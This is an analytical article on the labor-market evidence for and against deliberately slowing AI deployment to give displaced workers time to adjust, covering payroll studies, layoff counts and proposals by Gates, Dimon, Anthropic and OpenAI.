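# Slowing AI deployment to give workers time to adjust

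## What pacing means, and what AI has done to jobs so far

Firms mostly set their own pace in adopting artificial intelligence, based on what it costs them and what it saves them. Pacing means deliberately slowing that adoption, or introducing the technology in stages, so that people who lose work to it have longer to find something else. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) recounts that nearly a decade ago Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, suggested a "robot tax", partly to slow automation and give society more time, and partly to pay for retraining. Such proposals were barely on the policy agenda in Washington until 2026. They are now on the agenda, along with the usual reply, which is to let the technology spread and help the people it harms.

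### What there is to slow

Arguments about "slowing AI" tend to conflate four things. A developer can take longer to train a new model. It can delay releasing a finished model, or release it in stages. Other firms can be slow to adopt the model. Firms that already use it can slow the displacement of workers by moving staff to other work or by letting the workforce shrink only as people leave. The dispute about workers concerns the last three. Calls to slow training come mostly from a separate fear that the models themselves will be dangerous.

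Deployment covers both a developer's release of an AI system and a customer's use of it. Adoption is the share of firms or tasks that have switched to a technology. Displacement is the loss of a job or task because a machine now does the work. A government might well want adoption without displacement. The "brakes" in the Brookings framework, for example, restrain the automation of labor while the use of AI continues to expand.

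So far, AI has spread much faster than it has displaced workers. A Census Bureau working paper, summarized in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in a business function in late 2025 and early 2026. The figure was 32 percent when weighted by employment, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. Two-thirds of the adopters mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs because of it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported in December that Census figures put the share of businesses using AI at about a quarter. The share of workers using AI is higher than the share of firms, since employees can use a chatbot whether or not their employer has adopted AI. Surveys from 2024 and 2025 cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*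 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that close to 50 percent of American workers used it.

### How workers adjust

When a machine takes over someone's work, several things can happen next. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for the United States, and actual times vary a great deal with age, place and the state of the economy.

| Route | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
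| Attrition | The employer stops replacing people who retire or quit | Years: with forty-year careers, retirement alone shrinks a workforce by about 2.5 percent a year, and resignations add to that |
| Redeployment | The employer moves the worker to other tasks | Weeks to months |
| New employer | The worker finds a similar job elsewhere | Commonly two to six months |
| New occupation | The worker retrains, then searches | Months for a short certificate, two years or more for nursing or a skilled trade |
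| Moving home | The worker follows jobs to another region | Months to years, and many people never move |
| Early retirement | An older worker stops sooner than planned | Immediate, and few come back |
| Other labor-force exit | The worker gives up looking, sometimes on disability benefits | Often after a long search, and often for good |

Attrition and redeployment spare workers a period without pay, but an employer can rely on them only if it cuts jobs slowly. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to *Challenger Report*, a monthly count of announced job cuts (Blumenfeld, 2026). Over four years, that is roughly 5 to 9 percent a year, and retirements and resignations could cover much of it in many workplaces, but making the same cut in six months would require layoffs.

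Adjustment is slower and harder after a layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports a finding by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that a job search now takes about five weeks longer for workers displaced by AI, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. Some people never return to work. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, uses a model of retraining queues to study the effects of faster AI adoption. In the model's benchmark, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labor force persistently.

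The table omits people who do not yet have a job. An employer that shrinks by attrition protects its existing staff but hires fewer beginners, so some of the harm falls on young people. Most of AI's measurable effect on jobs so far seems to be of this kind.

### What the data show

The best-known evidence is a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, economists at Stanford, who first published it in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a large language model could speed up or take over an occupation's tasks. They then compare employment across the groups for each age band.

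The study finds no widespread displacement overall. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left their employment in the most exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, which is the study's headline figure. The gap was 15 percent in the July 2025 data. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

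Three further findings bear on AI's role in the declines. The declines appear in occupations where people mainly use AI to hand over tasks, with no similar pattern where they mainly use it as an aid. Base pay has hardly changed. The gap comes from hiring. Young workers' hiring rate fell further in exposed occupations than elsewhere, while the rate at which they left or lost jobs fell at least as much as elsewhere. A rule against AI layoffs would therefore have done little for young workers, the group with the clearest losses.

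Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, studied whether AI has raised unemployment among the workers most exposed to it. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if a language model could in theory do it faster and people already use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to assistance. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude's observed use covered only 33 percent. Using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, they compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, the unemployment gap between the two groups has changed by a small amount that is indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that the method could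 detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it could miss a smaller effect.

They also found a 14 percent drop, relative to 2022, in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations, and no such drop among older workers. The result is barely statistically significant, but it comes from a different dataset and is in the same direction as the payroll data. Slower hiring also helps explain why unemployment has changed little, since a graduate who cannot find a first programming job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and may go back to school or take other work.

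The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looked at the whole labor market. Its researchers, writing for Brookings, say they tracked the occupational mix, meaning how workers divide among occupations, for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should shrink as a share of the total. According to the summary in Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before generative AI spread, and exposure to AI was unrelated to employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later update reached much the same result. These findings are mostly compatible with the Stanford work. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample,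 so a sharp fall in their employment hardly shows in a total.

Evidence from France is more encouraging. Aghion and colleagues (2025), whose firm-level work Levy Yeyati cites, find that AI adoption can raise employment on average, with the effect depending on how firms use the technology. This suggests that adoption doesn't always lead to job loss. The finding is less informative about workers as a whole, because an adopting firm can grow by taking customers from rivals, which then cut staff.

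In the latest US figures, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, took this as a sign of an economy at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. A pessimist could take it as displacement that the unemployment rate misses, since the rate counts only people looking for work as unemployed. An aging population and lower immigration would also shrink the labor force, and the monthly totals do not separate these causes.

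Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are rising from a low base. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which publishes a monthly count, recorded 75,321 announced cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October, though Blumenfeld puts the year-to-date total at 692,510, down 41 percent from 2025. Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 percent, to AI. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 percent of all cuts and 160 percent more than a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an account of Challenger's report by the Chinese financial site 中财网.

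Much of the November jump, to more than sixteen times October's AI figure, probably comes from Procter & Gamble's plan for the next four years. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, against 2,304 a year before, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790.

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared its count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI since 2023 with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. A laid-off copywriter would have to learn a new trade, and perhaps move, to take one of those construction jobs. Lichtenberg also reports that the bank's forecasters expect the current "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year.

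### Why attribution is hard

An employer's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs, and it can lead to overestimates or underestimates. Some firms have an interest in blaming AI. The Brookings report mentions the charge of "AI washing", in which a company presents cuts as a pivot to AI to hide earlier over-hiring and look resolute to investors. Other firms use AI to avoid filling vacancies but announce nothing, so those jobs aren't counted.

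Timing also makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on jobs. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, as technology companies were coming down from a pandemic hiring boom. Borrowing costs and inflation were still holding back hiring in the latest figures, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Researchers try to account for this by comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI, reasoning that a general slowdown should hit both. But these occupations also differ in many other ways. In the Anthropic study, the most exposed workers earned 47 percent more than the unexposed and were almost four times as likely to hold a graduate degree.

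In their primary sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for interest-rate exposure or leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points and leaves it only weakly significant. Which estimate is better depends on why education changes the result. If graduates have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is nearer the truth. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

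Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed up to the middle of 2020, and have lost about 30 since. About 13 of those 30 points reverse the pandemic boom, but the other 17 leave these workers in a worse relative position than in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal would not explain. The result may also depend on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Stanford economists call their results descriptive, not causal, which seems right. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much, and it has not so far put large numbers of experienced people out of work.

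It may get harder to tell which job losses AI caused just when that matters most. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, finds that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, job losses from AI will be hard to separate from those caused by a recession. Hindsight does not always settle such questions. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that studies of industrial robots still reach opposite conclusions about employment.

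### The main positions

People disagree about how AI will affect jobs before they disagree about policy. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sorts them into the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much white-collar labor within about a decade; the patient, who expect the change to take several decades; and the excited, who expect AI to create more work than it eliminates.

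Supporters of early limits on AI deployment expect AI to displace workers faster than they can move to other jobs. They want the limits in place before the layoffs, because people who leave the labor force seldom return.

*Slow only past a threshold.* Others would let AI spread while governments monitor the labor market and prepare stronger measures to use if the damage passes a set level. Anthropic, which in June 2026 published a policy framework built around scenarios of economic impact, is the most prominent company to take this position. The approach depends heavily on accurate measurement, since a trigger tied to unemployment could go off in an ordinary recession and miss a hiring freeze.

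Opponents of pacing argue that delay forgoes gains that could benefit everyone, and that governments should instead spend money on helping the people who lose out, through income support, retraining or wage insurance. Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job.

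## The case for slowing the rollout

Most people who want AI to enter workplaces more slowly also expect it to do a great deal of good, but they object to the timing. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) calls for a plan to make the good outweigh the bad. In a shortened version, *Guest essay*, he says he wants more time because the benefits and the problems are arriving together, and the people who need the most time to prepare have the least. He gives the example of a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot.

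### Who wants a slower rollout

Bill Gates first made the case in a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz (Delaney, 2017). He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so governments should tax a robot at a similar level for doing the same work. He also said governments should be willing to "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" while they worked out how to help the places hit hardest. He thought taxing robots was better than banning them.

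Gates now wants to tax AI tokens, the units used to meter AI use, as well as robots. According to the essay, such a tax would "slow the rush away from human labor a little" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). He would design it to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education. He also suggests keeping some jobs "Human Reserved" (Axios, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*). Some would be reserved permanently, and others temporarily to protect workers too far into a career to start another. AI might enter some occupations over years or decades. He told Axios that even in an extreme version, he could not get the share of reserved jobs above 40 percent.

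Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, is often quoted on the same side, but he would slow only layoffs, and only if the change went too fast for society. "You can't lay off 2 million truckers tomorrow," he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to Banking Dive. Asked whether he wanted the government to stop his own bank from making mass layoffs, he said "we would agree", if that was what it took "to save society". Yet in the same discussion he said of AI, "you're not going to slow it down" (HRD's *'Civil unrest': JPMorgan's CEO warns of risks with rapid AI rollout*). A month later he told investors that he was not predicting a problem, only urging people to plan for one (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*). His bank was meanwhile deploying AI aggressively, and he expected it to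 employ fewer people within five years.

Some legislators and unions want action sooner. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes taxing AI to pay for a mass employment program. His main aim is to raise money, but the tax would also make it more expensive to replace people. Lawmakers in several states have introduced bills to keep AI from replacing particular professions. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract after a long strike in 2023, but few workers could follow their example. Brookings notes that just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionized.

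### Retraining and hiring can absorb only so many people at once

One argument for slowing AI deployment is that AI could displace workers faster than training, job matching and hiring can return them to work, because it can take over tasks in many occupations at once. This adjustment capacity is limited and grows slowly, since colleges need teachers to expand training and employers can hire only when they have vacancies. A long wait for work is itself harmful. If all this is true, the same number of job losses will do less damage spread over a longer period.

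Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 displaced workers can find new jobs each month and that AI displaces 1.2 million in total. If the losses are spread evenly over one year, 100,000 people lose their jobs each month and only half as many find new ones. By the end of the year, 600,000 are waiting for work, and it takes another year for them all to find it. Displaced workers wait six months on average. If the losses are spread evenly over two years, no backlog forms.

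Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under President Clinton, argues for slowing AI deployment in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. "Speed matters," he writes. He cites research that long-term unemployment scars people more deeply than almost anything except the death of a spouse or child. Employers also screen out applicants who have been out of work for a long time, which can prolong their unemployment. His model is the "anti-surge" provision that Clinton secured in trade legislation on China, which allowed the United States to pause sudden surges of Chinese imports. President Bush blocked its use, which Sperling counts among the failures of the period. Sperling is defending his own administration's policy, but the provision is a useful example because it would have restrained sudden increases in imports without affecting ordinary trade.

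AI is not yet displacing workers in the United States faster than the economy can absorb them. Employers attributed about 13,000 announced job cuts a month to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, while several million people start new jobs every month. Even if the true number of cuts is several times higher, the economy as a whole can absorb these workers, although particular occupations may not be able to. Brookings attributes the limited disruption so far mostly to the time firms take to rearrange work around a new tool. This delay is unplanned and could shrink as firms gain experience.

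### Workers cannot insure against losing an occupation

For many people, the ability to do a particular job is their most valuable asset, and they cannot spread the risk of losing it the way an investor spreads money across companies. Private insurers don't cover this risk, because they would face claims from a whole occupation at once and would struggle to tell layoffs caused by AI from others. A firm that automates does not bear the worker's loss, so it has little reason to consider it when deciding how fast to move. Supporters of a slower rollout conclude that firms left to themselves will automate too quickly, and that governments should slow them down. Economists have formally modeled this argument under the name "gradualism".

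The last step is open to challenge, because the obvious remedy for missing private insurance is public insurance. There is a case for pacing only where public insurance falls short, as it does in the United States. Unemployment benefits there are temporary, and Anthropic (2026) cites research showing that household spending drops sharply when they run out. Money may also not fully replace a lost job. Gates argues that nobody should expect a 55-year-old who has spent a whole career in construction to move to an elder care facility and find the work fulfilling.

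### Some losses are permanent, and a delay can be ended

One argument for slowing the rollout is that nobody knows how much displacement is coming, so governments should risk the mistake they can undo. A government can lift restrictions that prove too strict, but it has no similar way to give a 58-year-old back the last years of a career if AI spreads too fast. Gates warns that "waiting until people are already displaced or underemployed will be too late", and points to research linking factory closures to opioid deaths in parts of the country.

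Delay can also do permanent harm. A patient may die before an AI-assisted treatment arrives, which is one reason Gates would target his tax. Restrictions can also outlast their purpose, because people in a protected occupation have a strong incentive to lobby for an extension. The argument for slowing deployment is therefore strongest for narrow restrictions with a fixed end date, and much weaker for a general slowdown of AI.

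### A slower start gives governments time to learn

In 2017, Gates wanted time partly to find out "which transition programs have worked". Governments learn this by running programs and following participants for years. People who lose their jobs before the results come in get worse help than those who lose them later, so a slow start to the rollout would let more of them get the better help.

Governments have a lot to learn about helping workers adjust. According to Anthropic, studies of wage insurance show good results in the United States and less encouraging ones in Canada and Germany, and the evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. Many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems that buckled during the pandemic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company commits $200 million to research, including large trials of promising policies.

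But a slower rollout helps only if governments use the extra time. AI displaced few people in the years after Gates first proposed his tax, so governments got the slow start he wanted without having to impose the tax. Washington made little use of that time. Governments could easily make just as little use of a deliberate slowdown if it came without funded trials and a deadline. They also couldn't learn much from a complete halt, because they need some displaced workers to test their programs on.

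### Sudden mass layoffs could destabilize politics

Dimon's example of self-driving trucks illustrates this argument. He accepts that the trucks would save lives, cut fuel costs and reduce road wear. He would still phase them in, because drivers earning six figures might have to take jobs that paid $25,000, and he thinks that many such losses at once would lead to civil unrest. If he is right, the unrest would also harm people whose jobs were never at risk, and a slower rollout would be worth some lost efficiency. His example exaggerates the typical loss, since most truck drivers earn well under six figures.

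Gates makes an argument for slowing down that should interest people who want AI to spread quickly. Without solutions, he expects some groups to push for stopping AI development and deployment altogether, so a modest slowdown now might prevent a much harsher one. The public is worried. Pringle cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. Such worry is still far from unrest, and neither man offers evidence about how many layoffs, or how sudden, it would take to cause unrest.

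### Slowing only past a threshold

Anthropic's economic policy framework would restrict the pace of AI deployment only once the damage was severe. It sets out three tiers of response for the United States, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals | Measures that could affect pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing | Tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers when they adopt AI |
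| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out | Support in principle for rules and incentives, with no specific tool |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, perhaps including a basic income or public wealth funds | Taxes on AI use, as a possible source of revenue |

At the second tier, Anthropic says it would back government rules and incentives that slow how quickly firms displace workers. These would have to apply uniformly, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning, which is close to the argument from capacity, is that an economy can normally absorb disruption, but past some point no realistic mix of retraining, job matching and mobility would restore full employment.

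The advantage of the conditional approach is that the country gives up nothing by preparing for mass displacement that never comes. Its weakness is that the second tier starts only when unemployment reaches 10 percent. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so about 10 million more people would have to be out of work first. Many of the permanent losses would have happened by then, and the unemployment rate would not count people who had left the labor force. Anthropic advises governments to watch labor force participation, wages and other signals, but it sets no thresholds for them.

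The framework also lacks a tool for controlling the pace of deployment in its second tier, where it would matter most. The measures listed there are income support, retraining and help with job searches. The closest alternative is the first-tier tax credit for keeping workers, which Anthropic acknowledges can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. Anthropic wants governments to design their responses in advance, but it leaves them to work out how to control the pace.

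Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells the technology and, according to Brookings, was preparing in June for what could be one of the largest stock offerings in history. A high threshold postpones any loss of sales, and uniform rules would protect the company from rivals who did not slow down. But Anthropic also volunteers that governments may one day need to restrain its customers, and it lists a tax on its own product as an option, which few sellers do. Its commercial interest is a reason to examine closely where the threshold is set, but has no bearing on whether having a threshold is a good idea.

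### Steering technology when compensation is costly

Anthropic relies on *Steering Technological Progress*, by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), for the claim that governments should sometimes steer or sequence a technology's rollout. Korinek and Stiglitz ask which innovations a society should prefer if it cares about workers' incomes as well as total output.

An earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), sets out the basic model. Output is F(ℓ, A), where ℓ stands for the labor and capital that people own and A for the technology in use. Competitive firms choose whichever A produces the most. A planner who could move money between people at no cost would choose the same technology and then share out the proceeds. The interesting case is a planner who cannot move money at all, so that people live on what their labor and capital earn. She chooses A to maximize

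W = Σ θᵢ uᵢ(cᵢ), where cᵢ = F_ℓ(ℓ, A) · ℓᵢ

Here cᵢ is person i's income, uᵢ is the well-being it brings, θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person, and F_ℓ is what each unit of labor or capital earns under technology A. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the planner will accept somewhat lower output for higher wages. She automates fewer tasks as she gives more weight to workers.

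A made-up example shows how the choice between technologies depends on the safety net. One technology produces 100, split evenly between workers and owners. Another produces 97, with 60 going to workers and 37 to owners. If transfers cost nothing, the first is the better choice, because owners can give workers 10, which brings workers to 60 and leaves owners with 40. But some of each dollar transferred may be lost to administration or weaker incentives to work and invest. If the loss exceeds about 23 cents, owners have to give up more than 13 to deliver 10, and both groups do at least as well under the second technology. The 2026 paper reaches the general result that steering is worth more when safety nets are less efficient. Its authors also suspect that the large transfers needed after mass displacement would be politically hard to sustain.

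This supports pacing only indirectly. The 2021 model compares technologies at a single point in time, so it can be used to favor an AI assistant over an AI replacement, but not to determine how fast either should spread. The 2026 paper also finds that as technology erodes the value of labor, the benefits of steering rise at first, then decline past a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. Anthropic's tiers follow a similar path. The company warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income to employment when society may need to separate the two.

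### Braking displacement without braking AI

The Brookings framework sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Its brakes slow the replacement of workers but not the use of AI in general. For example, a college could let its teachers use AI to prepare lessons but would still have to employ teachers. Other brakes would require a human to make certain decisions, or require employers to assess the effects of automation before changing people's jobs.

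The distinction is easy to apply when the law can name a job and require a person to do it. It is harder to apply in an ordinary office, where the same software may help ten people work faster and lead their employer not to replace the next two who leave. No one has decided to automate a job, so a regulator has no decision to review. Yet the clearest effects of AI so far have appeared in weaker hiring. The categories are also hard to separate. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace workers, and Brookings classes them as steering deployment, though Gates proposes a similar tax partly to slow it.

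### Would this have slowed every past technology?

One objection is that the same argument would have justified slowing nearly every invention that made the world richer. Tractors and computers also put people out of occupations they could not insure, and some of those people never recovered. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a related objection in 2017, saying that Gates's robot tax risked being "protectionism against progress". Gates replies that critics overlook the wider value of work, and that a society enriched by AI can "afford a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

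A better answer to the objection is that AI may differ from earlier technologies in speed and breadth. The move from farms to offices took several generations, as Gates points out, so much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other work. It also created jobs that needed human thought, which AI can increasingly replace. Electric power took decades to spread through the economy, and Brookings judges that AI is already moving much faster. Supporters can also accept part of the objection. Sperling thinks the United States should have slowed the surge of Chinese imports, and it is not absurd to think the same about a few past technologies.

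This answer makes the rest of the case depend on the argument from capacity. Workers could not insure themselves against the tractor either, and a farmhand's losses could be just as permanent, so those two arguments do not by themselves set AI apart. AI would be different if it displaced workers faster than they could adjust, but the US data do not yet show that. For now, the case is stronger for preparing ways to slow deployment than for slowing it across the whole economy. Gates worries that the preparation itself will take years.

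## The case against slowing the rollout

Some people who oppose slowing AI in workplaces expect machines to do almost all work, while others expect decades of modest change. Opponents make four separate arguments, and someone who rejects three may still oppose a slowdown because of the fourth.

### Protect workers, not jobs

The first argument is that governments should protect people's living standards, not their jobs. If AI can do a job more cheaply than a worker, the country can let output grow and give the person who lost the job a share of the gains. Economists can show that this is better than holding the technology back under idealized conditions, including transfers that cost nothing.

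The best-known recent version is OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, a set of proposals for a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people. OpenAI's summary of the proposals, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes safety nets that expand automatically. The government would first get existing programs such as unemployment insurance working properly, then define in advance the cash, training and wage insurance that people would receive once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. Anthropic's framework also has thresholds, but past the second one Anthropic would support rules to slow displacement as well, while OpenAI's thresholds trigger only aid.

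OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund, which would invest in AI companies and the firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. The company doesn't specify where the money would come from. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5 percent of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. After ten years, a fund that kept its shares would own a little over a fifth of each company. Altman has also suggested a much smaller transfer, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, according to a news report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. Five percent of a company worth $1 trillion would be about $150 for each American. At a 4 percent return, that would pay each of them about $6 a year, so such a fund could replace lost wages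 only if it were vastly larger.

None of OpenAI's twenty ideas would slow deployment for the sake of workers. Several would speed it up, including cheap and widespread access to AI and faster expansion of the electricity grid. Audits before release could delay a few models, but only those that pose national security risks. The proposal closest to a slowdown would give workers a formal say in how their employers use AI, which could slow adoption where workers object.

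Altman wants more time for public debate because he thinks it leads to better decisions, and he hopes to gain that time by starting the debate early. But at the launch event, recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), the panel gave March 2028 as the company's goal for an automated AI researcher. That would leave less than two years between the proposals and a system that could speed up AI progress further.

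The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* in November 2026. It starts from the premise that the pace and scale of job loss are uncertain, and that this is no excuse for failing to help workers now. On this premise, the pace of job loss is something to prepare for, which is compatible with slowing AI or leaving it alone.

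Supporters of pacing can reply that help is likely to come later than the layoffs. An employer can deploy AI without a vote in Congress, but a wealth fund needs legislation, money and an agency to run it. People who lose their jobs in the meantime must rely on existing programs. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends building on one of these, unemployment insurance, because it already exists in every state. But benefits vary so much between states that Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls the system a patchwork and advocates a national one.

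A promise to share the gains also doesn't bind whoever holds them later. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill with several measures resembling the company's new proposals, including audits and incident reporting. The bill was about safety, not jobs, and OpenAI may have objected to its details or to state regulation as such. Even so, its opposition is a reason to judge the company by the laws it supports.

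Income support may also replace only part of what people lose with their jobs. Sperling's definition of economic dignity includes both the ability to provide for a family and the chance to pursue purpose and meaning. If he is right, even generous payments would leave some displaced workers worse off. That is a reason to help them find good work, but it justifies keeping them in their old jobs only if other good work is scarce.

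### Adoption is already slow

A second group, which Tawil calls "the patient", sees no need to slow AI deployment because organizations are slow to change. It includes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology". The group doubts that AI can do many complex jobs or that firms can rely on it. Even if a model is right 99 percent of the time, someone may have to check all of its work because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

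Those who favor patience also argue that organizations will be slow to adopt AI even if the models are good. A company's records may sit in dozens of incompatible systems, and much of what its staff know may not be written down. Someone has to decide who is liable when the software makes a mistake, and licensing laws may require a professional to do the work. Electricity faced similar obstacles. Factories had to rearrange their floors to get the most out of it, which took more than forty years. Advocates of patience therefore regard limits on AI's spread as premature and probably counterproductive. They would collect better data and make targeted improvements to social programs.

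AI adoption no longer looks slow compared with that of electricity. If the Census figures for the start and end of 2026 are comparable and growth stays linear, half of US firms will use AI by about 2030. But using AI is very different from replacing people with it, and very few adopters have reported cutting jobs because of it.

OpenAI's usage data also show that people use AI for much less than it can do. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, compares the tasks people bring to ChatGPT with those language models could in theory speed up, and finds that use lags behind capability in every job category. The data cover consumer accounts, so they may miss some automation inside companies, and they show what people use ChatGPT for but not what jobs they hold. Even so, friction seems to be holding back displacement for now, as those who counsel patience argue.

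The best reply is that change that is slow on average can still be sudden for the people affected. Richmond finds about three times as much ChatGPT use in jobs at higher risk of automation as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* also warns of abrupt disruption in particular industries and occupations, even if change across the economy takes years.

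The friction that slows adoption could also disappear quickly. The writer Gwern, in the *‘tech economics’ directory*, argues that firms' habits hold back technologies that already work, until a crisis leads firms to adopt them rapidly. This fits the Goldman Sachs finding that companies save automation layoffs for downturns. New firms have fewer old systems and habits to change. Tawil describes an experiment in which early-stage startups chosen at random for training in using AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. If firms like these take customers from established companies, workers could lose their jobs even if their own employers are slow to adopt AI.

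The friction argument is also a weaker objection to a conditional limit than it first appears. If adoption stays slow, a limit that applies only when displacement speeds up will never take effect, and it will require little work beyond setting it up and monitoring the data. Opponents would have to argue instead that governments would set the limit badly.

### Governments would pace it badly

Many opponents argue that to slow automation where it would do the most harm, a government has to know which jobs are at risk. The usual starting point is an occupation's exposure to AI, but Richmond calls it "too blunt" to predict job losses. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, yet most jurisdictions require by law that a person certify each transcript.

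Measures of exposure to AI also leave out how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets each worker in an occupation produce 25 percent more, and the price of the work falls by 20 percent. The number of jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up about 12 percent | Down about 11 percent |
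| 1.0 | Up 25 percent | None |
| 1.5 | Up about 40 percent | Up about 12 percent |

The same technology can shrink one occupation and expand another, so a government that slowed AI wherever exposure was high would also hold back hiring in some occupations that were about to grow.

Richmond tries to do better by combining exposure with estimates of how far demand would grow and whether the work still needs a person. By this method, 18 percent of US jobs are at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 percent are in occupations that may shrink but will still need people, 12 percent could grow because of AI, and 46 percent are likely to see less change. Both added estimates come from a language model, GPT-5.4. For teachers, its estimate of the elasticity of demand was between 0.3 and 0.45, while a published study of Wisconsin found 0.72. Richmond warns that the categories are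 not forecasts of job losses, and they would be a weak basis for deciding where the law should forbid automation.

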